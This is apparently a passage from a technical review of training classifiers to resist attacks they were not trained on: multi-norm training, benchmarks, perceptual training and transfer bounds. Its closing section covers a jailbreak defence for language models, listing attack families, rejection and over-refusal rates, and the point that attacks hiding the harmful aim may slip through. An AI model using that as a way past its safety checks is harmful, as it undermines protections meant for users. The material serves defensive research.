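In the earlier version of the benchmark, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested whether adding a second kind of attack to training helps. A network's score was its accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy they could get by training on that attack, averaged over six held-out attacks. An ordinary network scored 14.0, and the best network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks scored 50.7. Training on whichever of an $\ell_2$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack did more damage took twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9.

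For each batch of adversarial training, Kang and colleagues drew the attack's size uniformly between zero and a maximum, which amounts to a simple prior over attacker strength. They found that this improved accuracy against smaller distortions. Raising the maximum did not reliably help against other kinds of attack. As the $\ell_\infty$ maximum rose from 4/255 to 32/255, the score under $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the score under the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A prior that covers stronger attackers of one kind can therefore make a model worse against other kinds.

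Kaufmann and colleagues got somewhat better results from a network trained with a learned noise generator, which prepares it for attacks under several norms. It averaged 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. They describe this as a rise from 21.4% for the best network trained on one norm, but their results for the same architecture include an $\ell_2$-trained network with 45.8%. If that is the right baseline, the gain is about 5 points.

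Adding PixMix, a form of data augmentation, to $\ell_\infty$ training produced a similar gain without a second attack. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, PixMix scored 15.0% alone, but combining it with $\ell_\infty$ training at a budget of 8/255 raised the mean from 41.4% to 47.4% and also improved accuracy on unaltered images. Variety from harmless changes to the training images can evidently help, so it is harder to attribute the benefit to a model of the attacker.

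### Average and worst-case performance

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The types include perturbations bounded by three different norms, small shifts in pixel positions, elastic warps and colour changes. No model was trained on all nine types.

For each attack $P$, they divided a model's accuracy by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained specifically on $P$:

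$$r(P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

They reported the average and the minimum of this ratio. Suppose a model scores 40% under one attack and 3% under another, while the specialised networks score 50% and 60%. The ratios are 80% and 5%, so the average is 42.5% and the minimum is 5%.

The highest average in the 2023 comparison was 67.76, but the highest minimum was 3.30. Random guessing would score at least 10 on both measures, because it is right a tenth of the time on ten classes and no specialised network can exceed 100% accuracy. Every model therefore did worse than guessing against at least one attack. The best models offered real protection if the attack was drawn at random from those tested, but almost none if the attacker could choose among them.

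The model with the highest average score was trained on attacks in three norms, using the same kind of noise generator, and on additional images. Without those images, the method scored 63.54, below the 65.44 of a model trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks but with a million synthetic images. More data may therefore have mattered as much as more kinds of attack.

In a separate experiment with perceptual attacks, longer training raised the average but lowered the minimum, mainly because of elastic warps. The average alone would therefore have been a poor guide to when to stop training.

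These comparisons provide little direct evidence about Bayesian defences. *MultiRobustBench* focuses on models that always return the same answer for the same input, which excludes a network that draws new weights for every prediction. ADT would qualify because it trains a single set of weights. The scores are also old. Robust accuracy under the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget has since risen, but that does not establish how much the other scores have improved.

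### Averaging, maximising or widening the set

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compared several ways of training one network to resist different attacks. Their alternative to averaging over attacks keeps the worst-case objective but widens the set of attacks to approximate every change a person would not notice.

People's perception has no simple formula, so they used LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activations of an image classifier. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of normalised activations for image $x$, the distance is

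$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) searches for the most harmful $x'$ with $d(x,x')\le\epsilon$, where $d$ is the LPIPS distance, and trains on it. To check whether this distance matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for a second each and asked whether they were the same. Across types and strengths of attack, the average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference.

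The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The "All four" column counts only the images that a network classified correctly under all four attacks in the preceding columns. The last column shows accuracy under a strong perceptual attack that searches within an LPIPS limit.

| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Warps | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
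| $\ell_\infty$ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Warps only | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One of the four at random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Average loss over the four | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| Highest loss of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
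| PAT | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Training on the average loss gave a mean accuracy of 41.2% over the four attacks, compared with 40.0% for training on the highest loss. But an attacker who can switch between the four would do more damage to the network trained on the average loss, which was half as accurate under warps as the other. Neither method carried over well to the perceptual attack, where both scored 1.1%.

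The result for random selection suggests that methods that sample attacks can train poorly. Picking one attack per training step, each with probability 1/4, gives the same gradient on average as averaging all four losses, but the network trained this way scored 0.7% under all four attacks, compared with 14.7% for the averaged loss. The optimisation probably caused the gap, because sampling uses about a quarter of the computation and successive steps push the weights in different directions. MIX draws a separate attack for each image, so each batch contains several kinds, which should reduce this problem.

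PAT had the highest accuracy under all four attacks without training on any of them, and it took a quarter of the time that averaging or maximising did. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a version of PAT reached 32.5% accuracy under five attacks combined, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, PAT was about 15 points less accurate than the averaged network.

Much of this success comes from worst-case training over a wider set of attacks, not from transfer to attacks outside that set. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test, nearly all the images that were vulnerable to $\ell_2$ attacks or warps were also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. But PAT used a faster, less thorough search for attacks during training, and the stronger search reduced its accuracy to 9.8%. PAT's set also leaves out conspicuous attacks, such as a patch stuck on part of the picture.

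Kaufmann and colleagues later tested PAT on distortions less like those in the original experiments. On 100 ImageNet classes it averaged 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on a norm. That lead is much smaller than in the original tests, though averages tend to show smaller differences than tests that require a network to resist every attack.

### What theory says about transfer

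In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) derived a bound that shows when robustness to a source threat model $S$ extends to a larger target $T$. For an image $x$, $S(x)$ contains the altered versions available in training, and $T(x)$ contains those available to the attacker. Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the expected worst-case losses over the two sets, and let $h$ be the part of the network that turns an image into features. The derivation has three steps.

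1. Find the image in $T(x)$ with the highest loss and the image in $S(x)$ with the highest loss. Since $S(x)$ is part of $T(x)$, both images lie in $T(x)$.
2. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between features, the difference between the two losses is at most $K$ times the distance between the features of these images.
3. That distance cannot exceed the largest distance between any two images in $T(x)$. Averaging over the data gives

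$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;K\,V(h,T),\qquad V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

A trainer can't measure the variation $V(h,T)$ without knowing the attack $T$, but can measure $V(h,S)$ for the training attack $S$. The gap is controllable if there is an increasing function $s$, which goes to zero as its input does, such that $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor $h$ the trainer might use. For example, suppose the features are linear and the $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5 in training and 1 in the attack. Doubling the budget doubles the variation, so $s(v)=2v$.

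Such a function does not always exist. If $S(x)$ contains only the clean image, the source variation is zero for every network while the target variation can be large, so low variation in training provides no information about the attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that a suitable function exists for linear features under norm-bounded attacks if the weights meet a condition. They did not prove this for neural networks in general, and they caution that the bounds can be loose.

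With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, training with a penalty on the source variation raised a ResNet-18's accuracy against an attacker who could also warp the image from 0.8% to 34.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. With $\ell_\infty$ training, the penalty raised accuracy against all the tested attacks combined from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points. Constraining how a network responds to familiar attacks can therefore help against unfamiliar ones, without a distribution over attackers.

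For a distribution over attacks, a simple inequality shows how much protection the prior itself can guarantee. Let $p$ be the attack distribution in training and $q$ the new attacker's distribution. If $q$ never gives an altered input more than $C$ times the probability that $p$ gives it, and the loss is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]\;\le\;C\,\mathbb{E}_p[L].$$

If the trainer included the new attack with weight $w$, then $C$ is at most $1/w$. If the trainer gave the new attack's outputs probability zero, no finite $C$ exists, and the prior can help only if the network responds to the new attack much as it does to attacks the prior included.

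### From pixel changes to rotations

A model trained on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value may face an attacker who rotates the picture by 10 degrees. If the image is black on the left and white on the right, the rotation moves the edge by more than two pixels near the top and bottom. Some values there change by all 255 levels, about 32 times the limit used in training. The $\ell_2$ length of the change is about 11, or 22 times the usual limit of 0.5.

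No attack distribution within the training budget includes the rotated image. Raising the $\ell_\infty$ budget until one does would not help, because a budget of 255 levels lets the attacker replace the image with any other, including one from a different class, and no classifier could resist that.

The two kinds of change can also affect a network's features differently. A feature that measures the angle of the edge would barely change when each pixel value changes by 8 levels, but the rotation would shift it by 10 degrees. A network can learn to keep such a feature steady under every training attack and still give the wrong answer when the picture is rotated. The warps in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment are a related case because they also move parts of the picture. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network's accuracy fell from 49.0% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks to 4.8% under warps, and training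 on warps gave almost no protection against pixel changes.

Now suppose the trainer adds rotations to the prior with a weight of 0.2, spread equally over the 21 whole-degree angles from −10 to 10, and gets the average training loss down to 0.3. The average loss on those rotations is then at most $0.3/0.2=1.5$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.22 for the correct label. An attacker who always picks the worst angle can do more damage. Each angle has a weight of only $0.2/21$, so the loss at one of them could be as high as 31.5. The actual loss might be much lower, but the training average doesn't guarantee it. To defend against that attacker, the trainer would need to train against the worst angle rather than the average.

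The prior need not include the exact attack if it includes similar ones. Smooth warps that move pixels by up to half a pixel would cover a one-degree rotation, which moves the corners of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.4 pixels, but not a 10-degree rotation, which moves them by nearly 4. Only a test could show whether a network trained on the small warps would also resist the larger rotation.

### Held-out attacks on language models

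Language models face a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. An attacker can rewrite a request in many ways that no budget like those used to limit pixel changes can describe. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts a model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. The defence learns which heads to adjust and by how much.

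The original version trained on three families of harmful prompts: plain requests, requests inside human-written templates, and requests with text added by an optimisation algorithm. A further experiment trained it on one family at a time, with the other settings unchanged. Wrongly refused requests (over-refusal) are measured separately.

| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks rejected, average | Benign requests passed | Over-refusal |
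|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Human-written templates only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| Optimised prompts only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |

Variety in the training attacks made almost no difference to the average. A model trained on templates alone rejected more attacks than one trained on all three families, though it also refused slightly more requests that it should have answered. The plain-request result is the most striking because that training set contained no jailbreaks, and an image classifier trained without attacks usually has almost no accuracy under them.

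One possible explanation is that a jailbreak changes the wording around a request but leaves the harmful aim in place. If the defence acts on features that represent the aim, plain harmful requests share those features with jailbreaks, even when the wording differs. An attack that also hid the aim would be a harder test. The averages could obscure such a weakness, because a family of attacks that made up a tenth of the test could succeed a third of the time while the overall rejection rate stayed above 96%.

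This experiment compares fixed sets of training prompts. It does not test Bayesian adversarial learning, because it neither varies a prior over attackers nor updates one as attacks arrive. A Bayesian test would give each attack family a probability, revise those probabilities as the defender intercepted prompts, and report the rejection rate separately for a family the prior had left out.
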